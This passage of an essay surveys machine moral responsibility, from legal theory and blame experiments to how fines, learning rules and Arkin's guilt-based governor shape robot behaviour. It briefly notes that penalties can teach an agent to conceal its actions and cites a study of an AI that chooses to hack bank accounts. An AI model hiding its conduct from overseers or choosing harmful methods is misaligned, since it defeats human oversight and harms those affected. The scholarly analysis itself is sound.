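Simmler and Markwalder approach the question from criminal law, where guilt means culpability, not a feeling. Suppose people learn that delivery robots sometimes cut through the arcade. They could come to expect it and keep out of the way, as they do with icy pavements, or they could keep insisting that robots must stay out. Simmler and Markwalder think criminal law exists to support the second response. When someone breaks a rule, punishment shows everyone else that they can still rely on it. The punishment's force is mainly symbolic, so it does not depend on how the offender experiences it.

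Simmler and Markwalder argue that culpability already depends on what people attribute to one another. Courts cannot prove that an offender had free will, and science cannot settle the question for them. People treat one another as persons who choose freely, and the law follows. The law also treats companies as persons, because people have come to expect things of them. If people one day treated robots as participants in social life who could let them down, courts could find robots guilty too. They say this has not happened yet.

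Some lawyers object that an offender must be able to experience punishment as a personal evil. Simmler and Markwalder mention companies in reply. They also answer that criminologists still disagree about whether punishment deters individual offenders, and that the law would be paralysed if it had to wait for proof that punishment affects them. Their point about deterrence seems to miss the objection, because a sentence can be very unpleasant for an offender without affecting what he does next.

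They also say that a fine would need to have consequences for the robot, perhaps because it could earn and lose money. This fits awkwardly with their claim that punishment works as a symbol, because a fine of imaginary money would do if the symbol were enough. If a fine needs more than symbolic force, the question of what a robot can lose remains.

Their account may describe fairly well when a society would begin to convict robots, but it is less helpful on whether the society would be right to do so. The court at Falaise may have restored people's confidence that killing children was forbidden, but the sow was still not guilty. Wallace's objection to Schlick applies here too, since a convincing show trial of an innocent person could support a rule. Simmler and Markwalder insist that attributions of guilt are not arbitrary, because they must serve the function of criminal law. That requirement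 still allows mistaken convictions that serve this function.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders avoid the problem by separating accountability from responsibility. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* describes the resulting "mind-less morality", in which an artificial agent can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. We choose which features of its behaviour to observe and set a threshold for them. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any violate it. For the delivery robot, the threshold might be a maximum speed near pedestrians.

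An agent is accountable in this sense roughly when it is the source of the good or evil, whether or not it deserves reproach. The child in McCarthy's letter can therefore use "bad robot" with a clear meaning, and the operator has grounds for removing the robot from the street. The robot doesn't need feelings to be accountable in this sense, because this kind of accountability doesn't involve blame. Holding the robot accountable is therefore an alternative to holding it morally responsible, and gives no reason to think Sparrow is wrong about responsibility.

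### The Extension Argument

Bernáth thinks that most philosophers who would extend moral responsibility to machines without consciousness rely on much the same reasoning. He calls it the Extension Argument, and finds full versions in the work of Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage:

1. There are no differences relevant to moral responsibility between highly developed machines without consciousness and adult human beings.
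2. If there are no such differences, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by the overall results of doing so.
3. It could turn out that holding such machines responsible has good results overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good results overall, then that kind of being is responsible.
5. Therefore, it could turn out that machines without consciousness are morally responsible.

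Hage supports the first premise by arguing that experience has no effect on the physical world. Physical events have physical causes, so a felt intention cannot move anybody's arm, although the brain state that goes with it can. If experience has no effect in humans, its absence from a machine can hardly matter. Dennett supports the later premises by arguing that when we hold people responsible, somewhat arbitrarily, they take fewer risks with their own characters. He thinks no one would care about being responsible if it did not serve some social purpose like this.

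Bernáth first objects that the argument treats moral intuitions inconsistently. Its defenders use science to dismiss the widespread belief that consciousness matters to responsibility, but they rely on the second and fourth premises, which are also moral or conceptual claims and are more controversial than that belief.

They could say that moral intuitions are generally reliable unless science overturns them, and that it has overturned only this one. Bernáth replies that the scientific evidence would then have to be extremely strong, and many philosophers dispute it. He also argues that Hage's reasoning would lead us to deny that experience exists, because physical explanations no more require experience than they require its effects. If we reject that conclusion because we plainly have experiences, we should also accept that when a hammer hits a finger, the pain helps to make us pull the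 hand away. And if Hage did deny that experience exists, he would also have to deny that there is any pleasure or suffering to make the results of a practice good or bad.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Bernáth objects that responsibility depends on the past, not on what blame would achieve. Wallace made a similar objection to Schlick. Bernáth also argues that it is unfair to hold agents responsible when they are not, whatever the benefits. These objections seem decisive against the view that blame is deserved if it is useful. They do not count against penalizing robots to get better results, as long as nobody claims that this makes the robots guilty.

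His objection to the third premise is less convincing. He says nobody can estimate the long-term results of such a large change in morality, since philosophers can't even agree whether holding people responsible does more good than harm. But the premise claims only that the results could be good. A town could try different rules for delivery robots and compare accidents, complaints and how carefully operators behaved. This would not reveal every effect on morality, but we accept less complete evidence for many other reforms.

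The first premise also has support that Bernáth does not consider. Semler argues that an agent could have the abilities needed for moral agency without consciousness. Her argument allows that experience has effects. Pain may well make a person pull her hand away from a hammer, while a robot withdraws its gripper for some other reason. Bernáth's criticism of Hage does not apply to this argument. The remaining objection, that blame aims at painful emotion, rests mainly on his example of the woman who felt nothing.

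Bernáth recommends that defenders of machine responsibility instead follow Strawson and argue that a community's practice of blaming determines who is responsible. If people spontaneously came to blame machines, the machines would then be responsible. He warns that this may not work for machines without consciousness, because we may be unable to blame something without regarding it as conscious. Simmler and Markwalder mention a British experiment in which people avoided lying to a humanoid robot so as not to hurt its feelings, which suggests that blaming a machine and regarding it as conscious can go together. If the pedestrian resented the delivery robot because she thought it had felt contempt for her, and an engineer convinced her that it had felt nothing, she might stop resenting it, or she might go on resenting it because it had known she was there.

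## What people expect when a machine does harm

Psychologists and philosophers have studied reactions like the pedestrian's by giving people short invented stories and asking whom they blame. They change one detail of the story, such as whether a robot can feel, to find out how much that detail matters to people.

### Robots that feel and robots that only seem to

In 2015 Joshua Shepherd asked people to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Shepherd told some participants that the robots really feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, and told others that the robots do none of these things. The first group tended to judge Sal free and morally responsible, and the second group tended not to. The descriptions differed in conscious deliberation as well as feeling, so the second group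 may have excused Sal because it did not consciously deliberate.

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall followed this up in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* with two experiments on students at Georgia State University. The first had 324 participants after exclusions. Some read about robots that people could tell from humans only with an X-ray. A robot called Taylor yells when a car door slams on its hand, and guards the hand until someone can fix it. Another, Sam, spills water on a woman and apologises profusely. Some of these participants read that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had supplied all the information the robots needed. A control group read about humans who did the same things.

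Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The free will statements included ones about whether the robots could do otherwise and whether their actions were up to them. The moral responsibility statements were about whether the robots deserved blame, punishment and reward. Other statements covered reasoning, sensations such as hearing music, basic emotions such as fear, and "Strawsonian" emotions such as guilt and pride.

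The robots scored lower than the humans on every measure, although they behaved identically. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) similarly found that people mostly deny sensations to silicon robots that behave just like living beings. Whether the robots had learned or came preprogrammed made no detectable difference. This is a little surprising if ordinary people share Hakli and Mäkelä's worry about installed goals, though the story mentioned installed information rather than goals.

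Participants who thought the robots had conscious experiences also attributed more free will and responsibility to them. However, some people may be more willing to attribute all of these qualities to robots. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore assigned 278 participants to read either that the robots actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, or that they only appear to.

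Participants rated the conscious robots higher on free will, but the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = .05). Ratings of moral responsibility and the ability to reason did not differ significantly. So participants could apparently imagine a robot that reasons well and feels nothing, and the experiment gives no clear sign that they held it less responsible.

Nahmias and colleagues also found that ratings of both kinds of emotion could account for the difference in free will ratings. Once they allowed for these emotion ratings, describing the robots as conscious made almost no further difference. Ratings of sensation did not help predict free will ratings.

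Nahmias and colleagues' explanation is that a free agent's choices must matter to it. Nothing can matter to an agent that never feels satisfied when things it cares about go well, or disappointed when they go badly. Such feelings require phenomenal consciousness, so free will does too. Véliz similarly assumes that an agent without feelings can't value anything, but Nahmias and colleagues also offer their explanation as an account of what ordinary people think. If they are right, people would hesitate to say that the delivery robot went through the arcade of its own free will, because neither the three minutes nor the ban mattered to it.

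The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The ratings of emotion and free will came from the same questionnaire, so people may have inferred emotions from free will rather than the reverse. The explanation also fits the results for free will better than those for responsibility, which Nahmias and colleagues call inconsistent. Shepherd did find a difference in responsibility, both when Sal stole the wallet and when Sal returned it. His participants judged a particular act by one robot, whereas the second student experiment described no particular acts, and this may have affected the answers.

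### Thinking and feeling as separate qualities

Some psychologists would expect people to readily blame an intelligent robot for harm even if it had no feelings. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued that people see two main qualities in a mind, agency and experience. Agency, the ability to plan and act, mostly determines whether people think a being can do right and wrong. Experience, the ability to feel, mostly determines whether they think it can be wronged.

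Testing this requires changing one quality without changing the other, which is difficult. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants about an imaginary assistant called Corion. They varied whether Corion directed itself and whether it could feel. One version switched itself on and stopped its calculations to read about the wind, while another took intense pleasure in a cool breeze.

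Participants who read that Corion directed itself rated its ability to feel about 30 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it did not. Participants who read that it could feel rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. So people told that a robot has one of these qualities tend to assume it has some of the other. An experimenter who tells people that a robot feels pain may unintentionally suggest that it also makes its own decisions.

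Feeling did more than autonomy to make people think that AIs deserve moral consideration, while autonomy did more to make AIs seem threatening. In the first two experiments, participants also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, but the researchers did not measure whether people thought Corion deserved the blame.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports how people assigned responsibility in real cases, such as one in which software put racist tags on photographs. On average, they gave the AI about 8 per cent of the responsibility, the programmer 40, the company 35 and the government 17. People who saw more thought, or agency, in the AI held it more responsible (a correlation of 0.36), and so did people who saw more feeling, or experience, in it (0.39). The two correlations are nearly equal, which doesn't fit the idea that only agency matters for blame.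 But the study didn't vary the two qualities separately, and people who saw one also tended to see the other, so these figures can't show how much each contributes.

People blamed the company less when the AI in the story had a name, an age, a height and a hobby, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*. A company could therefore benefit from giving its delivery robot a friendly name, whether or not the robot can feel anything.

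### Blame for an AI agent's own decisions

Recent experiments have studied AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote a story in which an AI raises money by hacking into bank accounts. They varied how much of this the AI decided and gave each version to 50 to 60 people. Participants rated separately how much the AI and the user were to blame, from 0 to 100.

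| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to make money by hacking banks | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The method: the user only asked it to make money | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the method | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People blamed the AI more when it chose the method itself, and whether it also chose the goal made no real difference. They blamed the user less when the AI chose the method, partly because she ordered a crime only in the first version. The arcade case is most like the second version, since the operator wanted the parcel delivered and the robot picked the route. The operator had also forbidden that route, so people might blame the operator even less than they blamed the user.

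An AI gets 74 points here and another gets 8 per cent of the responsibility partly because the stories and the methods of asking differ. Hacking a bank looks more deliberate than mislabelling a photograph. People who divide up a fixed total must also take blame away from the company to give it to the AI, while people who rate each party separately can blame everyone.

People do not always blame the machine more. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants saw the human as the greater cause. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people assign more responsibility to the human when a human and an AI work as a team, because they think the AI has less autonomy. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, used stories about driving, medicine and war in which humans and machines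 each acted alone. Breaking a norm increased blame by a similar amount for both.

### The punishment gap

People may blame a machine without wanting anyone to punish it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked about both blame and punishment in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They recruited 3,315 people in the United States and repeated the survey with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or completely autonomously. Participants then rated the agent from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very).

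| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted some punishment for the machines, though much less than for the humans. Yet on a five-point scale with negative numbers for disagreement, they doubted that punishing a machine would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They were somewhat more hopeful that it would reform the machine (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55), but a machine with neither would have nothing to take away. An earlier paper on the survey, *Will Punishing Robots Become Imperative in the Future?* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020), called this contradiction the "punishment gap".

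Participants disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Many wanted no punishment for machines at all, so others must have wanted more than the average of 1.42. Some of the contradiction may also come from averaging together people with different views, since those who expected punishment to deter or to give retribution wanted more of it. But these correlations were modest (0.34 and 0.28), and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted punishment despite their doubts.

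One study suggests that people who want to punish a machine may hope to reform it. Its own data give this little support, because participants who thought a machine could learn from punishment did not want to punish it any more than others did (a correlation of −0.02). Perhaps those who thought it could learn would be content for an engineer to retrain it, which is correction rather than punishment. Participants may instead have wanted to deter others, such as careless manufacturers, or to show that the act was wrong. Either motive would make wanting to punish a machine less contradictory than it looks.

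According to the 2020 paper, the awareness question was about whether people should attribute awareness to the agent, not whether the agent was in fact aware. Participants may not all have understood this the same way. The ratings therefore may not show that people are willing to punish an agent that does not know what it is doing.

### The retribution gap

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, had predicted a conflict of this kind. His argument goes roughly as follows:

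1. When somebody gets hurt, people want to find a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and some philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots become more common, they will cause more of the harm.
3. Robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving punishment.
4. The people who made or used a robot will often not deserve punishment for what it did either.
5. So people will look for someone who deserves punishment and find nobody.

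Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than gaps in liability. An insurer can pay the pedestrian's medical bills even if the delivery robot's operator took all reasonable care, but it cannot deserve punishment on someone else's behalf.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, tested the idea in the United States, Japan and Germany, using Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Many people therefore don't seem to notice any gap, because they see the machine as the wrongdoer. If Danaher is right about robots, these people are mistaken and may be blaming the humans too little.

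One response would be to give people what they want and punish the machine. Lima and colleagues suggested in 2020 that this might help victims to move on. But the research they cite found that people let go of a desire for revenge more easily when the wrongdoer went unpunished. More direct evidence comes from experiments in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026), in which people punished machines for doing wrong but got less sense of justice from it than from punishing humans. The researchers considered two possible reasons, that people want punishment to communicate something to the offender and that they want retribution.

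Whether people think a machine has been punished may also depend on the penalty. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) asks whether the public would regard deleting an AI, reassigning it or taking away its virtual assets as punishment. A pedestrian harmed by a robot might see its week in the depot as routine maintenance.

The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld has replied to Danaher that people can control their desire for retribution. On this view, we should resist the desire when nobody deserves punishment, rather than look for a substitute offender. If people who favoured a man for police chief learned about their bias, we would already expect them to guard against it next time, even if the man still felt like the better candidate. Likewise, the pedestrian may still want someone to suffer for her injury, but even a strong wish isn't evidence that anyone should.

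Kraaijeveld's advice seems right once somebody has established that nobody was at fault. Before then, anger can be useful because it may push people to find out whether the company tested its planner properly. A company that told victims to control their feelings while it withheld the robot's logs would be misusing the advice. According to Lima and colleagues, Henrik Skaug Sætra has argued that a conflict between public intuitions and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions, and surveys of punishment ratings don't measure whether it does.

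### Public opinion and what a machine deserves

Such studies could help a town decide how to treat delivery robots by indicating whether residents would accept a rule that takes a robot off the street after an accident, and whether giving the robot a human name would protect its maker from criticism. Studying people whom a machine has hurt would be a better way to learn what satisfies victims, because it is easy to recommend punishment for an imaginary robot. *Till I can get my satisfaction* lists the difference between what people say and what they do among its open questions.

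It is harder to infer from these results what a machine deserves. If most people said that the delivery robot deserved punishment, they might be assuming that it felt contempt for the pedestrian or understood more than it did. Nahmias and colleagues make the more modest claim that a philosopher who denies that free will requires consciousness should explain why most people disagree and why they are wrong. That is a fair request, but a good explanation would satisfy it even if it changed nobody's mind.

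On a view inspired by Strawson, a community's practice of blaming determines who is responsible, so public attitudes would count for more. Ratings of imaginary robots would still be weak evidence, because a practice must continue over time. People would have to keep blaming robots after learning how the robots work, and even when doing so meant excusing a company.

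## How penalties can change the behaviour of an agent without feelings

A town that penalises a delivery robot for entering an arcade also wants it to stay out next time, whatever residents think it deserves. The threat of a penalty works on people partly because they dread it. A robot without feelings can't dread a penalty, so something else would have to make the penalty affect its choice of route.

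### What fear does in people

Psychologists have studied people who seem to feel unusually little fear. In 1957 David Lykken asked psychopaths and a comparison group to learn a maze by pressing levers. At each step, one of four levers was correct, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. The psychopaths learned the correct levers about as well as the others, but they were worse at avoiding the shocks. They also sweated less in response to a buzzer that had previously come just before a shock.

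Later experiments suggest that the type of penalty matters. When Frank Schmauk varied it in 1970, psychopaths were again poor at avoiding shocks, but they avoided losing money about as well as other people. In 1986 Joseph Newman and David Kosson found that psychopathic prisoners made more responses that were penalised than other prisoners did when they could both win and lose money. The difference disappeared when they could only lose money. Perhaps psychopaths respond to penalties they care about, but overlook them when pursuing a reward.

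Brain damage can leave people repeating choices that lose them money. In the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry such large losses that a player ends up $250 worse off after ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but carry smaller losses, so ten cards leave the player $250 better off. Most people learn to prefer the second pair. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, keep going back to the first pair, and some do so even after working out that those decks are bad. Healthy players start to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad deck, but these patients don't. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings steer people away from bad choices.

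Patients with this damage may instead struggle mainly to unlearn a first impression. In the original task, the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to change their minds about them. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, these patients did about as well as healthy players. The missing sweat response may be a sign of their difficulty rather than its cause.

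The people in these experiments all have feelings, so the experiments can't show what an agent without feelings would do. But they suggest that fear helps deter people in two ways. It makes a penalty matter to them, and it brings the penalty to mind while they can still choose differently. Something unfelt might be able to do either. Cogley points out that even in people the sensation of pain can occur without its unpleasantness, and expects that engineers could let a robot monitor its parts for damage without any unpleasantness.

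### A fine that the robot can foresee

A robot that plans ahead can take a penalty into account by ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the delivery robot scores its options in points. The trip through the arcade is worth 10 points more than the trip by the street, which we can set at 0. The town's wardens catch one in five robots that enter the arcade, and a robot that they catch loses F points. The robot's expected score for the arcade is therefore:

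10 − 0.2 × F

The robot will obey the ban if the arcade's expected value, 10 − 0.2 × F, is less than 0, so the fine F has to be more than 50. With a fine of 40, the expected loss is only 8 points, so the arcade is still worth 2 and the robot will go. Raising the fine to 60 increases the expected loss to 12, which makes the arcade worth −2, so the robot will stay away. At exactly 50, the robot would have no preference.

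The result also depends on how likely the robot thinks the wardens are to catch it. The table gives the expected score for the arcade at three estimates.

| Fine | Robot expects a 10% chance | Robot expects a 20% chance | Robot expects a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 60 | 4 | −2 | −8 |

So the town could keep the fine at 40 and hire more wardens, provided the robot found out about the new wardens. For this robot, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. But criminologists generally find that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher sentence does.

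The robot doesn't need to feel anything to make this calculation. Regulators already use similar reasoning on companies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes sanctions against price-fixing and similar schemes as penalties designed to make the expected payoff from colluding lower than from complying. It gives the example of the 329 million euro fine that the European Commission imposed in 2025 on the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo for sharing sensitive information, dividing up markets and agreeing not to poach each other's staff.

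The arithmetic works only if several conditions hold:

- The penalty must set back one of the robot's goals. A fine in pounds means nothing to a planner that counts only minutes. A week in the depot means nothing to a planner that tries to make each trip fast but doesn't care how many trips it makes.
- The robot must believe the threat. It needs to know about the rule and the fine, and to think detection likely enough. Hidden cameras that it has never heard of won't keep it out of the arcade the first time.
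- The robot must plan far enough ahead. If the fine arrives on Friday and the planner looks no further than the next doorstep, the fine doesn't enter its calculation.
- The robot must be the one that pays, which is harder to establish when a company can copy its software. If the town sends the bill to the operator and the robot's own score stays the same, the operator has a reason to change the robot, but the robot has no reason to change its route.

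For the fine to work, the robot also needs another way to deliver the parcel. If the street were closed and missing a delivery cost the robot more than the fine, the fine would not keep it out of the arcade.

The first condition is hard for the town to meet in practice, because it may not know how the robot's points are assigned. If the company set the value of three saved minutes at 100 points, a fine of 60 would be useless even if the wardens caught the robot every time, because the robot would still gain 40 points. Many people sometimes treat fines this way too, but most have other reasons not to run somebody over. A robot that obeys only to maximise its points has no such reason, so any mistake in the size of the fine matters more.

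Since a lower chance of detection makes the arcade worthwhile again, penalties can also teach an agent to conceal what it does.

### A fine that the robot learns from

A simpler robot might not be able to reason about fines at all, but could still learn from paying them. It might keep an estimate of what each route is worth and adjust the estimate after every trip. A common rule in reinforcement learning moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way:

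new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate)

Suppose the robot has used the arcade many times without paying a fine, so its estimate for the arcade is 10. Its estimate for the street is 0. The town then introduces a fine of 60, and the wardens catch the robot on its next two trips.

On the first of these trips, the result is 10 − 60 = −50. That is 60 below the estimate, so the estimate falls by 6, to 4. This is still higher than the estimate for the street, so the robot goes through the arcade again. The second result is also −50, which is 54 below the new estimate, so the estimate falls by 5.4, to −1.4. The estimate for the street is now higher, and the robot switches to the street.

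The robot was unlucky, since the wardens catch only one robot in five. If it makes a few trips without a fine after the first penalty, its estimate starts to rise again. After two such trips, the second fine still makes it switch. After three, the estimate is back up to about 5.6 and the second fine lowers it to just above 0, so the robot keeps using the arcade until the wardens catch it again.

Bad luck can also make the learning robot abandon a route that is good for it on average. A fine of 40 would not deter the robot that plans ahead, because the arcade is still worth 2 points. But three fines of 40 in a row would lower the learning robot's estimate from 10 to 6, then to 2.4, and then to −0.84. Once it has switched to the street, it collects no new information about the arcade. Unless its designers make it try other routes occasionally, it will stay away even after the town abolishes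 the fine. The robot that plans ahead would return as soon as it received information about the change.

It is doubtful that the learning robot expects a sanction when it avoids the arcade, because it has only a low numerical estimate for that route and nothing that represents the wardens or the fine. The estimate does not show why the robot now goes by the street. The fine has changed the robot's behaviour, but this counts as deterrence only if having a low estimate that came from past fines is enough to count as expecting another one.

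The company could also get the robot to go by the street without a fine, by having an engineer type −1.4 into its memory. This correction would be quicker and probably safer, because the robot had to enter the arcade twice to learn from the wardens and might have hurt somebody each time. But the town can use penalties without access to the robot's software. Penalties also let the robot adjust by its own methods, taking account of anything else it has learned about the two routes.

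However, penalties and correction differ very little if the company itself charges the fine. Engineers train many robots with much the same rule, by giving them low scores for bad results, so a fine of 60 from the company would be a training signal. We could still call it a sanction if the company charged it because the robot had broken a rule, but the robot's estimate would change in the same way if the company had charged it for some other reason.

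Many language models don't learn like this while they are in use, because their makers keep the networks' settings fixed after training. Such a model can respond to an earlier fine only if it can read about the fine, for example in notes it keeps. It would then have to work out what the fine meant for its next choice, much as the robot that plans ahead does.

### A number called guilt

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried a different approach for military robots, giving the robot an internal state that serves some of the functions of guilt. Arkin and Ulam (2009) presented a prototype in *An ethical adaptor* and thought the method could also suit robots that care for the elderly.

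The adaptor works alongside what Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call an ethical governor. They compare it to the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the motors and weapons that carry them out. It checks each proposed use of lethal force against a list of prohibitions written in logical form. One of them applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and notifies the operator and the robot's planner. If none applies, it allows an attack only if the robot's orders require one, and only after looking for the weapon and aim that would do the least harm to bystanders.

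The governor is a constraint, and a delivery robot could have a similar check between its planner and its wheels to stop it at the entrance to the arcade. This check is more reliable than a fine as long as the robot recognises the arcade and the people in it. Arkin and colleagues make a similar assumption about targets, and admit that the technology of the time could not identify them accurately in most situations.

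The adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. It keeps a running value for guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than the robot had predicted. According to Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, the calculation comes from a mathematical model of human guilt that two psychologists, Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, published in 2003. The basic rule for what happens next is short:

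If V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_l-ethical = ∅

V_guilt is the current level of guilt, Max_guilt is a limit set by the designers, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions the robot may take. When guilt exceeds the limit, the set becomes empty and the robot can no longer use its weapons. Arkin reports that the adaptor worked in simulations, but in a simulation the robot receives accurate information about how much harm it has done, which it often would not have on a real battlefield.

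The delivery robot could have the same state. Its guilt value might start at 0 and rise by 1 for every person it knocked down unexpectedly. At 1 it would have to keep to walking pace near people, at 2 it would lose access to every pedestrian street, and at 3 it would have to stop and call the operator. The engineers would also have to decide when the value should fall again. If it never fell, a robot in service for long enough would eventually reach 3 and have to stop, however careful it had become.

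This state differs from human guilt in that it responds to harm the robot did not predict. If the delivery robot had correctly predicted that it would knock down one shopper, its guilt would not rise. A person who foresaw the injury and went ahead anyway would have more reason to feel guilty than one who did not foresee it. Arkin's design relies on the governor to block attacks with unacceptable predicted harm, so the adaptor handles only the harm that was not predicted. A delivery robot without a governor would need a different rule.

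The guilt value also doesn't deter the robot by itself, because the robot doesn't anticipate guilt. After a collision, the value rises and the software removes some of the robot's options. But a robot that could plan ahead and knew the rule might predict that one more collision would bar it from every pedestrian street and slow its deliveries for weeks. It would then be careful in order to keep its guilt value low, and the guilt would work in the same way as a fine.

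Arkin's guilt value was programmed, whereas the emotion patterns Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from its training. A pattern for fear or guilt might influence how such a model responds to a threat, even though its makers didn't plan it. But Arkin's guilt value has to last from one attack to the next, and these patterns may not last that long, so a language model controlling a robot might do better with a written record of the harm it had caused.

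### Learning agents that penalise one another

Experiments with simple learning programs show that penalties can support rules among agents that were not designed to feel anything. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) tests such agents in two computer games where everyone does better if they cooperate.

In one of the games, agents eat berries and can replant them in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group gains if everyone plants the same colour. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Each agent also has an incentive to eat rather than spend time planting.

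An agent can show disapproval by hitting another with a beam. The first hit freezes the other agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the marked agent from the game for another 25 steps and takes away 10 of its points. The mark fades after 50 steps without a hit.

Every agent learned from a public record of who had hit whom and in what circumstances. It used the record to predict which behaviour the group would disapprove of, and received a small internal reward for hitting agents that behaved that way and a larger internal penalty for hitting any others. The researchers compared these groups with ordinary learning agents, which could use the beam but had no such record or internal rewards and penalties.

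In 20 runs of the berry game, the groups with the public record planted on average more than half of the berries in a single colour, and they collected more reward even after losing some to penalties. They also did better in the other game, where agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The number of beam hits stayed about the same in the berry game and went up in the pollution game, so the benefit must have come from hitting the right agents.

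Consistency seems to matter here. When an agent planted the colour that most of the group had settled on, others hit it less often than when it planted nothing or chose another colour. This made it easier for the agent to learn how to avoid being hit. Groups whose agents learned only from hits they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as groups with the full public record. If a town fined delivery robots in the arcade on some days and ignored them on others, the robots might learn slowly for the same reason.

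Penalties worked just as well for rules that nobody would have chosen. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because a few agents happened to plant blue early on and others began to penalise anyone who didn't. The agents learned only what the group disapproved of. An agent that stays out of an arcade because the group disapproves would also stay out of a hospital if others penalised it for going in.

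Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that penalties can help agents learn about a harm that comes too late for them to connect with its cause. Some berries in their game were poisonous, but the effects were delayed. Agents did better when others punished them for eating those berries, because the punishment was immediate. Pain often serves this purpose in animals, but here the penalty worked without being felt.

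The agents learned to obey and enforce the useful rule faster and more reliably when there was also a pointless rule against a harmless berry. The 2022 version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to follow and enforce rules in general. The advantage appeared in the middle stages of learning, and this evidence would hardly justify pointless bans in human communities.

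In all these games, the researchers decided what counted as a reward or a penalty for the agents. The experiments therefore show that penalties can work when they lower the score an agent learns from. They don't show whether a town could find a penalty that did this for a robot somebody else had built.

### Threats written into a prompt

People can at least try to threaten a language model in words. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested nine models with a short text game. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points, and its goal was to get as many points as possible. All nine chose 3 every time in 50 runs. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain. They varied the strength of the pain, either from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely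 mild" to "excruciating", and ran each version 50 times.

The idea came from research on animals, which may put up with more extreme temperatures for better food. If an animal accepts a little discomfort but not a lot, it is probably weighing the discomfort against the food. On the numerical scale, three of the models behaved in this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was low, and mostly gave up the extra point once the pain passed a certain level. Each extra unit of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by about 94 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only about 10 per cent for the small model LLaMA-3.1-8b.

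Other models ignored the stated intensity of the pain. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. LLaMA-3.1-405b took some account of intensity when it was given in numbers, but when the scale was in words it pursued points regardless of the pain. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", which suggests that it did not rank the words correctly. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play, and explained in one answer that it would not encourage self-harm.

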